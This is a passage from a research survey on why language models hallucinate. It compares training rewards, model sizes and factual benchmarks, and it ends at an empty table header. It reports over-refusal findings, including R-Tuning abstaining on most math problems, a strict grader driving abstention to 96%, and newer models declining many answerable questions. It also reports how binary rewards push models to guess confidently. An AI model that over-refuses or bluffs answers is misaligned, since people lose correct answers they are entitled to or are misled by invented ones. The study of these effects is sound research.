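The table gives all three rates for some of these experiments. Each arrow goes from the rate before training to the rate after it, except for PaLM 2-S, where the first figure comes from fine-tuning with the original answers. Where a paper leaves out one rate, it can be calculated from the other two.

| Model and test | Training signal | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
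|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, Wikidata questions (Gekhman and colleagues) | "I don't know" for unknown facts | 43.0 → 36.3 | 57.0 → 22.4 | 0 → 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four tests (Wei and colleagues) | right-or-wrong | 32.1 → 36.7 | 53.1 → 63.3 | 14.8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four tests (Wei and colleagues) | three-way | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four tests (Wei and colleagues) | right-or-wrong | 22.7 → 28.6 | 61.4 → 70.6 | 15.9 → 0.8 |
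| Qwen2.5 7B, four tests (Wei and colleagues) | three-way | 22.7 → 18.6 | 61.4 → 12.9 | 15.9 → 68.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four tests (Wei and colleagues) | three-way | 50.7 → 50.9 | 28.6 → 21.0 | 20.7 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimpleQA (Damani and colleagues) | right-or-wrong | 13.5 → 12.4 | 86.5 → 87.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimpleQA (Damani and colleagues) | confidence | 13.5 → 12.1 | 86.5 → 87.9 | 0 → 0 |
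| Qwen3 4B, SimpleQA (Wu and colleagues) | confidence | 6.2 → 5.8 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 0 → 0 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which have the same network, were trained on the same questions and had no documents to consult. The model trained with right-or-wrong scoring was wrong three times as often as the one trained with three-way scoring, a difference that parameter count can't explain.

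Right-or-wrong scoring raised accuracy by 4.6 points for Llama and 5.9 for Qwen, but this does not necessarily mean that the models could recall more facts. The share of Llama's answers that were correct was 38% before training and 37% after. Llama had started answering questions on which it used to abstain, and about a third of those extra answers were right.

Three-way scoring mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions. Compared with right-or-wrong scoring, it lowered Llama's correct answers by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 42.8 points. If the model had abstained on the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 18 points of correct answers, so it must have had some usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues also tried awarding a point for abstaining on any question that the original model had got wrong in all of 256 attempts,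 but this made almost no difference to the results.

Training raised accuracy more when the prompt included retrieved web pages. With the pages, right-or-wrong training raised Llama's average accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2%, and three-way training raised it to 44.4%. The reward could teach the model to use the pages better. Without them, the model had only the facts stored in its parameters, and neither reward helped it recall many more.

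### Ordinary reasoning training and a released model

Right-or-wrong rewards are also the standard way to train models to reason through mathematics problems. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on problems that have no solution. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models declined to answer these problems less often. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect on factual questions, where right-or-wrong scoring quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero.

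Song and colleagues' remedy was to mix unanswerable problems into the training. The model earned a point on these only for saying "I don't know", and on answerable problems only for the correct answer. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected score than answering when the chance that the problem has no solution is greater than the chance that the model's answer is right. This teaches a model to spot defective questions. But if a question clearly has an answer and the model doesn't know it, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most questions about birthdays and book titles are of this kind.

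Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a released model to decline questions it could not answer. Phi-4 very rarely got SimpleQA questions right, and it attempted progressively fewer of them during post-training. Its SimpleQA score still ended up below its base model's. The score, known as F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions attempted. A model that answers everything and gets 5% right has an F1 of 5%. If it then abstains on half of the questions and gets 3% of all questions right, its accuracy on attempted questions is 6% and its F1 falls to 4%, even though its wrong answers drop from 95% to 47% of all questions. Phi-4's developers preferred the final model's behaviour despite its lower score. Kalai and colleagues fear that most developers won't make that choice.

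### Better confidence in the same answers

The confidence reward barely changes accuracy or the error rate, because the model still answers every question. It can reduce false statements only if someone uses the stated confidence to decide which answers to accept.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the information needed for an answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. On the standard version of this test, calibration error was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the confidence reward, with almost the same accuracy. Averaged over six other tests, it was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 with the confidence reward.

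The prompt for the confidence reward also included instructions to think through doubts, and those instructions alone might have produced the gain. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the same instructions to the model trained on right-or-wrong scores. Its calibration error on the six tests fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.26 even without those instructions, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

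The improvement on obscure facts was much smaller than the calibration figures suggest, because the training mostly made the model less confident about everything. Calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.81 in the base model to 0.34. But a randomly chosen correct answer from the trained model had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The mean squared gap between confidence and outcome was 0.24, and giving every answer a confidence of 12%, the model's actual accuracy, would have reduced it to 0.11. The training worked better on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, where the correct answer had the higher confidence about 73% of the time, up from about 50%.

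In a harder test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and then evaluated it on SimpleQA. Accuracy stayed at about 6%, while calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. We can calculate from their results that if each model withheld every answer with less than 50% confidence, the original would still answer between 80% and 86% of the questions falsely, and the trained one between 40% and 46%. Some ability to recognise doubtful answers therefore carried over from mathematics to facts.

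Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge, and that their small model is on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first claim fits their data, within limits, but the second is too generous. Gemini's calibration error, 0.45, was about the same as the small model's, but Grok-4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. With a 50% confidence threshold, the small model would also still give at least seven wrong answers for every right one. Guo and Li's limit on confidence thresholds may partly explain this, since no threshold can separate true answers from false ones with the same confidence.

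Wu and colleagues had first tried the more direct method that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Each prompt gave a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$ points. In preliminary runs on mathematics problems, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It abstained too much when errors were not penalized, and still made mistakes when the prompt required certainty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method, RLEC, meant to fix this by making models follow a threshold in the prompt. The paper also points out that the fixed three-way reward builds one attitude to risk into the model, though a person preparing for a quiz and a person checking a drug dose want different ones.

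### Over-refusal and unfamiliar questions

A low error rate means little unless we also know how many correct answers the model gave up by abstaining. Wei and colleagues measured this loss by varying the reward for abstaining, using Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG benchmark with web pages in the prompt.

- At −0.5, answering pays above 25% confidence. The model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong.
- At 0, answering pays above 50% confidence. The model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong.
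- At +0.5, answering pays above 75% confidence. The model got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong.

The first step reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by about one point, while the second reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The results also depend on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based program, the model being trained learned to abstain on about 96% of the questions and got none right. A strict program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and a model that loses points for correct answers scores best by abstaining.

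Rewarding abstention may also slow learning. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model trained to abstain may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn which ones it could have solved. This matters more for mathematics than for birthdays, because repeatedly guessing one person's unknown birthday teaches the model nothing it can use for other people.

Models that learn to abstain on one set of questions often abstain on others too. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, three-way scoring cut Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 53.9% to 18.9% when it answered without documents, while accuracy fell from 34.0% to 33.2%. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, errors fell less, from 49.2% to 30.9%, and accuracy stayed at about 44%.

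Methods that rely on example answers can fail badly outside their training data. One method in the comparison, R-Tuning, resembles Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling in that it fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" wherever the original model fails. When Wei and colleagues tested the R-Tuning model on school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91.3% of them and answered only 2.4% correctly, while the original model got 83.0% right. The model trained with three-way scoring abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Fine-tuning on fixed labels apparently taught the R-Tuning model to abstain on anything that looked unusual.

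These tests of transfer are still narrow, because their factual questions were all short and had definite answers, much like those used in training. Long answers are harder to grade, and their grader is often a trained model that can be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues found that graders that overrate unfamiliar claims do more harm than those that underrate them. When they trained graders to be cautious about such claims, models trained with those graders wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

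### The same reward at several sizes

Wei and colleagues also applied the three-way reward to models of different sizes, which lets us compare the effects of size and reward directly. The table shows how three Qwen2.5 models performed on CRAG, with web pages in the prompt, before and after training.

| Parameters | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1 → 38.1 | 45.4 → 16.2 | 9.5 → 45.7 |
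| 7 billion | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 |
| 32 billion | 56.2 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 18.2 | 16.7 → 23.6 |

Before this training, larger models made far fewer errors. Afterwards, the error rates were nearly equal, and the smallest model had the lowest, but the gap in accuracy grew from 11 points to 20. Once all three models had the same incentive to abstain, size mainly affected how many questions they could answer correctly.

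This is some of the best evidence that size and reward affect different rates, but it comes from a single benchmark, which the models were also trained on. The web pages also complicate the comparison, because a larger model may be better at reading them. In the closed-book results, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B ended up with different error rates, 20.5% and 12.9%, despite their similar sizes and identical reward.

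The largest model in these experiments, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, is much smaller than many current models. Three-way training lowered its error rate from 28.6% to 21.0% with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5 had a higher error rate on the same four tests, 28.3%, but it answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for the trained Llama. The improvement was smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because the larger model made fewer errors to begin with. These experiments did not test whether a similar change of reward would have a large effect on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

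### The pretraining objective

All of these experiments started with a pretrained model, and none changed the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises. They are therefore strong evidence that post-training can raise or lower the error rate at a fixed size, but they provide little evidence about how a different pretraining objective would affect it.

Pretraining could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers behind the proof about pretraining, raised this idea in an interview with IBM Think but warned that it could have undesirable consequences. Researchers do not fully understand why predicting the next word with the standard loss works so well for generating whole documents, so they can't tell whether changing the loss would make the model worse overall. A direct test would require pretraining the same network twice on the same text,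 once with each loss, and comparing the two models on all three rates and on tasks unrelated to facts.

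## Whether larger released models answer more questions correctly

In the reward experiments, which held model size fixed, closed-book accuracy changed by only a few points. Accuracy varies far more among released models, which differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. Comparing released models shows whether size matters in real systems, but the results are harder to interpret than those of a controlled experiment because developers rarely change only the size.

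### Four sizes of T5

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared four sizes of T5, a Google model that learned mainly by filling gaps in web text. They fine-tuned each size on questions and answers and tested it without documents to consult. All four sizes were trained on the same text, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of released models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions.

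| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

Accuracy rose with size on every set, though a fiftyfold increase in parameters added only 7 points on Natural Questions.

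The last row concerns the training objective. Ordinary T5 training hides random stretches of text, many of which contain no facts. Roberts and colleagues continued pretraining the 11-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia sentences in which they hid only names and dates. This added 8.7 points on TriviaQA, more than the 7.2 points gained by going from 3 to 11 billion parameters. The extra training also gave the model more Wikipedia text, so the gain may not come entirely from hiding names and dates. Still, it is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that a network of fixed size learns more facts when training gives those facts more weight.

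The scores understate the models' absolute accuracy because the grader accepted only exact matches. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the grader had marked wrong and found that 40 were acceptable and another 17 were to questions that made no sense without more context. They estimated the model's corrected accuracy on Natural Questions at 57.8%.

### Counting the documents behind each fact

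Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that named both Dante and Florence. They did this for several collections of training text, including the one used to train BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters.

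The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly 10 documents covered the fact, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

People given the relevant documents did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test the effect of documents directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every training document relevant to a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

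The BLOOM models' accuracy on rare facts, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. Their paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$, and the size needed varied with the test. Both figures are thousands to millions of times the size of the largest BLOOM model in the trend. Kandpal and colleagues assumed in both estimates that only size would change, although they also suggested repeating the training text more often or changing the loss to focus on important facts.

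### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* extends the comparison to many families of models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven equal tiers. GPT-5 generated about 400 of them but rarely produced obscure ones, so most of the harder questions came from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists. Li sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not. The last column of the table shows how many points the 93 models with published sizes gained for each tenfold increase in parameters.

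| Tier | Reference model | Example | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Peter Druschel's research field | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Jeffrey Helt's research field | 8 |
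| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 2 |

Nearly every model knows the easiest facts and few know the hardest, so size makes the most difference in the middle. Averaged over the tiers, accuracy follows

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 24.2 + 15.9\,\log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 69% for one with 671 billion. Mistral 7B scored 37.6% and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 68.8%. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models.

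For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active on each token, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies. But in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent check of the study's first version, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) argue that the gap in $R^2$ exaggerates the difference between the two predictors. Active counts fall mostly between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers $R^2$. Estimates of model size from accuracy had a typical error of 1.69-fold for total parameters and 1.49-fold for active parameters.

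Fame alone did not determine which questions the models answered correctly. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Li suggests that a famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that, for rare facts, the number of documents naming only the subject or only the answer did not predict accuracy.

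### Why accuracy rises in a straight line with log size

In the storage experiments, the number of facts a network could hold grew in proportion to its size. The accuracy of released models on these question-answering tests grows only with the logarithm of size. Both can be true because some facts are far more common than others.

Suppose the training text contains a million facts, and the $k$-th most common appears $1/k$ times as often as the most common. This pattern, called Zipf's law, roughly describes many kinds of text. The 1,000 most common facts then account for about 52% of all mentions, the top 10,000 for 68%, and the top 100,000 for 84%. If a model stores common facts first, and people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them, each tenfold increase in storage adds 16 percentage points to the share of questions it can answer. With a billion facts instead of a million,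 each tenfold increase would add about 11 points.

Li attributes the straight line to this power law and says the number of stored facts grows logarithmically. In the example, though, the share of mentions grows logarithmically, not the number of stored facts. A test that picked facts at random from the full list would give a very different curve, because a model that stored 10,000 of the million facts would score 1%, and one that stored 100,000 would score 10%.

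Li's sorting of the questions also helps produce the line. The reference models are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and every tier counts equally. The reference models with 0.5 billion and one trillion parameters are four tiers apart, which is 57% of the score. If each model answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it, scores would rise about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the measured 15.9. The slope is therefore weak evidence about language models in general. It is more informative that models from 19 developers fall roughly in order of size, even though Li used only six models to sort the questions.

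### The densing law and facts

On general benchmarks, small new models often match large old ones. Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalized this trend in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's scores. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University, the team also develops MiniCPM, a series of small models for phones and similar devices.

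Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so the densities they report are relative and depend on the benchmarks. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the law includes parameter count but not computation. Small models may have improved because developers now use more computation to train them.

Li tested whether facts follow the same law, by fitting

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2\,t$$

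to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, where $t$ is the release date in months. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the rate Li uses, then each month has the same effect as multiplying a model's size by $2^{1/3.5}$. With a fitted $\beta_1$ of 0.149, accuracy should rise by about

$$\frac{0.149 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.0129$$

a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, which includes zero.

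Results differed on other benchmarks. The table shows how strongly scores depended on model size and how much they changed each month among models of the same size.

| Test | Open models | $R^2$ with log size | Points per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
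| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

Scores rose fastest on the tests that need the most reasoning and barely changed on the two tests of facts. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li did not choose its questions, though only ten open models had published scores for it.

Sturb and LawrenceC tested the result's robustness by controlling for developer and model family, leaving out versions that reason before answering, removing the reference models, and changing the scoring. The trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero in every test. They also point out that the densing law was not meant to cover factual recall, so the result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it.

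The data are less decisive about slower progress. At the top of the confidence interval, the number of facts models can recall per parameter would double about every 14 months. Li illustrates the densing law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold reduction in size over three years is equivalent to a doubling about every 11 months, which is much slower than the law predicts and would raise accuracy on Li's test by about 0.004 a month. The interval also excludes this rate, but only narrowly.

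### Compressible skills and incompressible facts

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. A better training method can produce a more compact way to do arithmetic or follow instructions, but it can't reduce the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary date.

This argument sets a minimum size for a given number of facts, but it does not imply that all models of one size must store the same number. That would follow only if their memory were full of facts, and LLaMA-7B's low scores suggest that it isn't. Better data or a different objective could improve such models, as the extra training on names and dates improved T5. Li's account also allows for improvement without added size, since storing skills more compactly would free parameters for facts.

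The flat trend therefore probably reflects what developers did between 2023 and 2026. Their improvements made models of a given size much better at reasoning but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. A developer who tried to pack more facts into a small model might do better.

### Size, training data and post-training

Developers usually train larger models on more text and with more computation, so a comparison across 19 developers can't separate the effect of size from the effects of data and computation. Comparing models of different sizes within one family helps, because a developer tends to use similar data and methods for the whole family.

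| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million: 14.3% | 27 billion: 46.5% | 16 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion: 17.0% | 72 billion: 49.7% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion: 39.2% | 70 billion: 52.2% | 14 points |

The gains, calculated from Li's scores, are close to the 15.9 points found across all developers, so differences between companies don't explain the overall trend. The amount of training text may still vary with size within a family.

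Models of similar size also vary in accuracy. Among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 34.0% and Ministral 8B 45.9%. On Li's line, a difference of 12 points corresponds to a fivefold or sixfold difference in size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8%, about as high as the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion.

Post-training can lower a model's score without reducing the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 58.9%, but a version trained further by another developer scored 38.4%, slightly below Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, scored 60.1% when it answered immediately and 77.3% when it reasoned first. Across 30 such comparisons, reasoning added an average of only 2.3 points, and it helped most on questions of medium difficulty. A model may therefore have stored facts that it doesn't produce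 when it answers immediately.

Li left some models out of the main fit because they declined too many questions or post-training had damaged their recall. Leaving them out was reasonable for estimating storage, but it makes size look like a better predictor of accuracy than it is. On the 100 models in the test of the densing law, $R^2$ was 0.815 instead of 0.910.

### How the choice of questions favours larger models

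While sorting the questions, Li dropped any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, reasoning that such questions are probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates and biases the test towards showing that larger models know more.

For example, suppose a small and a large model have each learned a random half of the facts, independently of each other. A quarter of the questions can then be answered only by the small model, and the filter removes these. The large model gets two thirds of the remaining questions right and the small one gets a third, although both have learned the same number of facts. The real bias is smaller, because the filter removed fewer questions and most of the 93 models were not used to sort the questions. It is strongest for the reference models, so Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from the size estimates.

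The filter can't account for the whole trend, because accuracy also rose with size in the work of Roberts and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues, who used existing question sets without such a filter. But it could have made the trend look steeper or tidier. Li checked the fit by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the rest, but this doesn't restore the questions the filter removed.

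Some of the remaining questions were also faulty. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Li later removed 89 questions, which improved the fit slightly. The hardest tier is still a poor measure of knowledge. SmolLM2-360M, which has 362 million parameters, scored 18% on it, and GPT-5 scored 17%. Half of that tier asks about researchers, and naming the right field without supporting detail earns half a point, so a model can earn points by guessing.

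### Estimating the size of closed models

Li also used the line in reverse, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that its code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it had not. Removing this step and the faulty questions reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. In a reply to their post, Li wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper in about four days without review, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

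The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even for models of known size, the interval spans about a factor of three in either direction, which means that most models' accuracy is within about 8 points of the line. The line is based on very few models above a trillion parameters.

### Known facts that a model declines to state

Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, even if the model has stored the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page also counts refusals as wrong in its listing of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Li thinks the score dropped mostly because Sonnet 4 was more willing to abstain, but the test can't measure how many of the declined questions it could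 have answered.

The flat trend over time could also be misleading if newer models know more but abstain more often. The first version of the study offers some evidence against this. It deducted a point for each wrong answer, which favoured models that abstained when unsure, and the scores still showed no upward trend.

For individual models, the scoring rule can matter more than any difference in knowledge. With no penalty for errors, the revised fit estimates GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, it estimates both at 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 tends to guess when it doesn't know the answer, while Opus 4.7 tends to abstain.

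## Whether larger released models invent fewer answers

A model that has stored more facts has fewer occasions to invent an answer. Size could also make a model better or worse at recognising that it doesn't know an answer. Some studies of released models have found that larger models fabricate more, while others have found that they fabricate less or that size makes no consistent difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions researchers asked and the totals they divided the errors by.

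### Misconceptions and the larger models of 2021

In the best-known early result, larger models did worse. For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people believe this causes arthritis, so the claim probably appears often in the web text used to train models.

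In each model family tested, the larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

Lin and colleagues blamed the training objective, which rewards models for imitating human text, including its misconceptions. To test this explanation, they edited the questions into trivia of the same form that didn't involve misconceptions. Larger models answered these edited questions more truthfully than smaller ones did.

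The scoring also favoured small models. A reply such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful, and the smaller models gave more replies that were true but uninformative. Lin and colleagues had tested many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right. This put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but it can't explain why GPT-J did worse than smaller models in the same family.

Later models did better on TruthfulQA, mainly because of post-training. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI wrote that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that the large improvement came after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's judgements of its answers. This fits Lin and colleagues' expectation that changing the objective would help more than adding parameters. But TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, and the training text usually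 contains the correct answers to those questions too, whereas it usually doesn't contain a stranger's birthday.

### Fewer evasions, more errors

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested the models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided far fewer questions and gave many more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers often missed the errors.

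Accuracy and the error rate can both rise when a model abstains less often. Suppose an early model gets 30% of questions right and 30% wrong, and abstains on 40%. Its successor gets 50% right and 45% wrong, and abstains on 5%. The successor gives more correct answers, but also 1.5 times as many wrong ones.

Size and instruction training often changed together in these families, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the models avoid fewer questions. The reward experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest it was training, since right-or-wrong scoring reduced abstention to nearly zero without any change in model size.

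On SimpleQA, two of OpenAI's small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, had nearly equal accuracy, at 24% and 22%, but the newer model abstained on 52% of the questions instead of 1%. Of the questions it answered, o4-mini got 24% right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. If o4-mini had abstained as often as the newer model, but on randomly chosen questions, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%. The newer model's accuracy was 22%, so it seems to have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, and the two belong to different generations, so they may differ in much more than how often they abstain.

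### A test that invites models to abstain

The broadest of these comparisons is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A second model grades the replies and would mark 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted.

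The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a},$$

where $c$ counts correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, and a model that abstained on everything would score zero. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025, since only three scored above zero.

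The models ranked differently on accuracy and reliability. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates, measured over the questions they did not answer correctly, were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of the questions but had the highest index, 4.8, because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

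Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, accuracy clearly rose with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored higher on the benchmark's index than other models of its size and some larger ones. When they launched the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its 51% hallucination rate was among the lowest.

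Jackson and colleagues' choice of questions may have made accuracy seem to rise less with model size than it does. They tested each question on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. If this removed questions that only the largest models could answer, it reduced those models' lead. Li dropped questions that weaker models got right and stronger ones missed, which biased the results the other way. Accuracy rose with size in both tests, so neither filter is likely to have created the trend.

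By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. A model this small can evidently avoid inventing answers, as OpenAI argued. But a program that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't establish that a model can distinguish facts it has stored from those it hasn't. That would also require its accuracy to be close to the share of the facts it could recall if it answered every question.

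### The same answers with three denominators

Artificial Analysis' 2026 results include some large models with very high hallucination rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94%, and the smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion, had 96% (*DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy, at 57%, but had a hallucination rate of 86% (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered only 25.1% of the questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, 28.1% (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026).

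We can calculate two other rates from these figures by dividing the same number of wrong answers by either the total number of questions or the number of answers given. The last column of the table leaves out partially correct answers. The table also includes a second version of V4 Flash, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in July.

| Model | Parameters | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of answers given (%) |
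|---|---|---|---|---|---|
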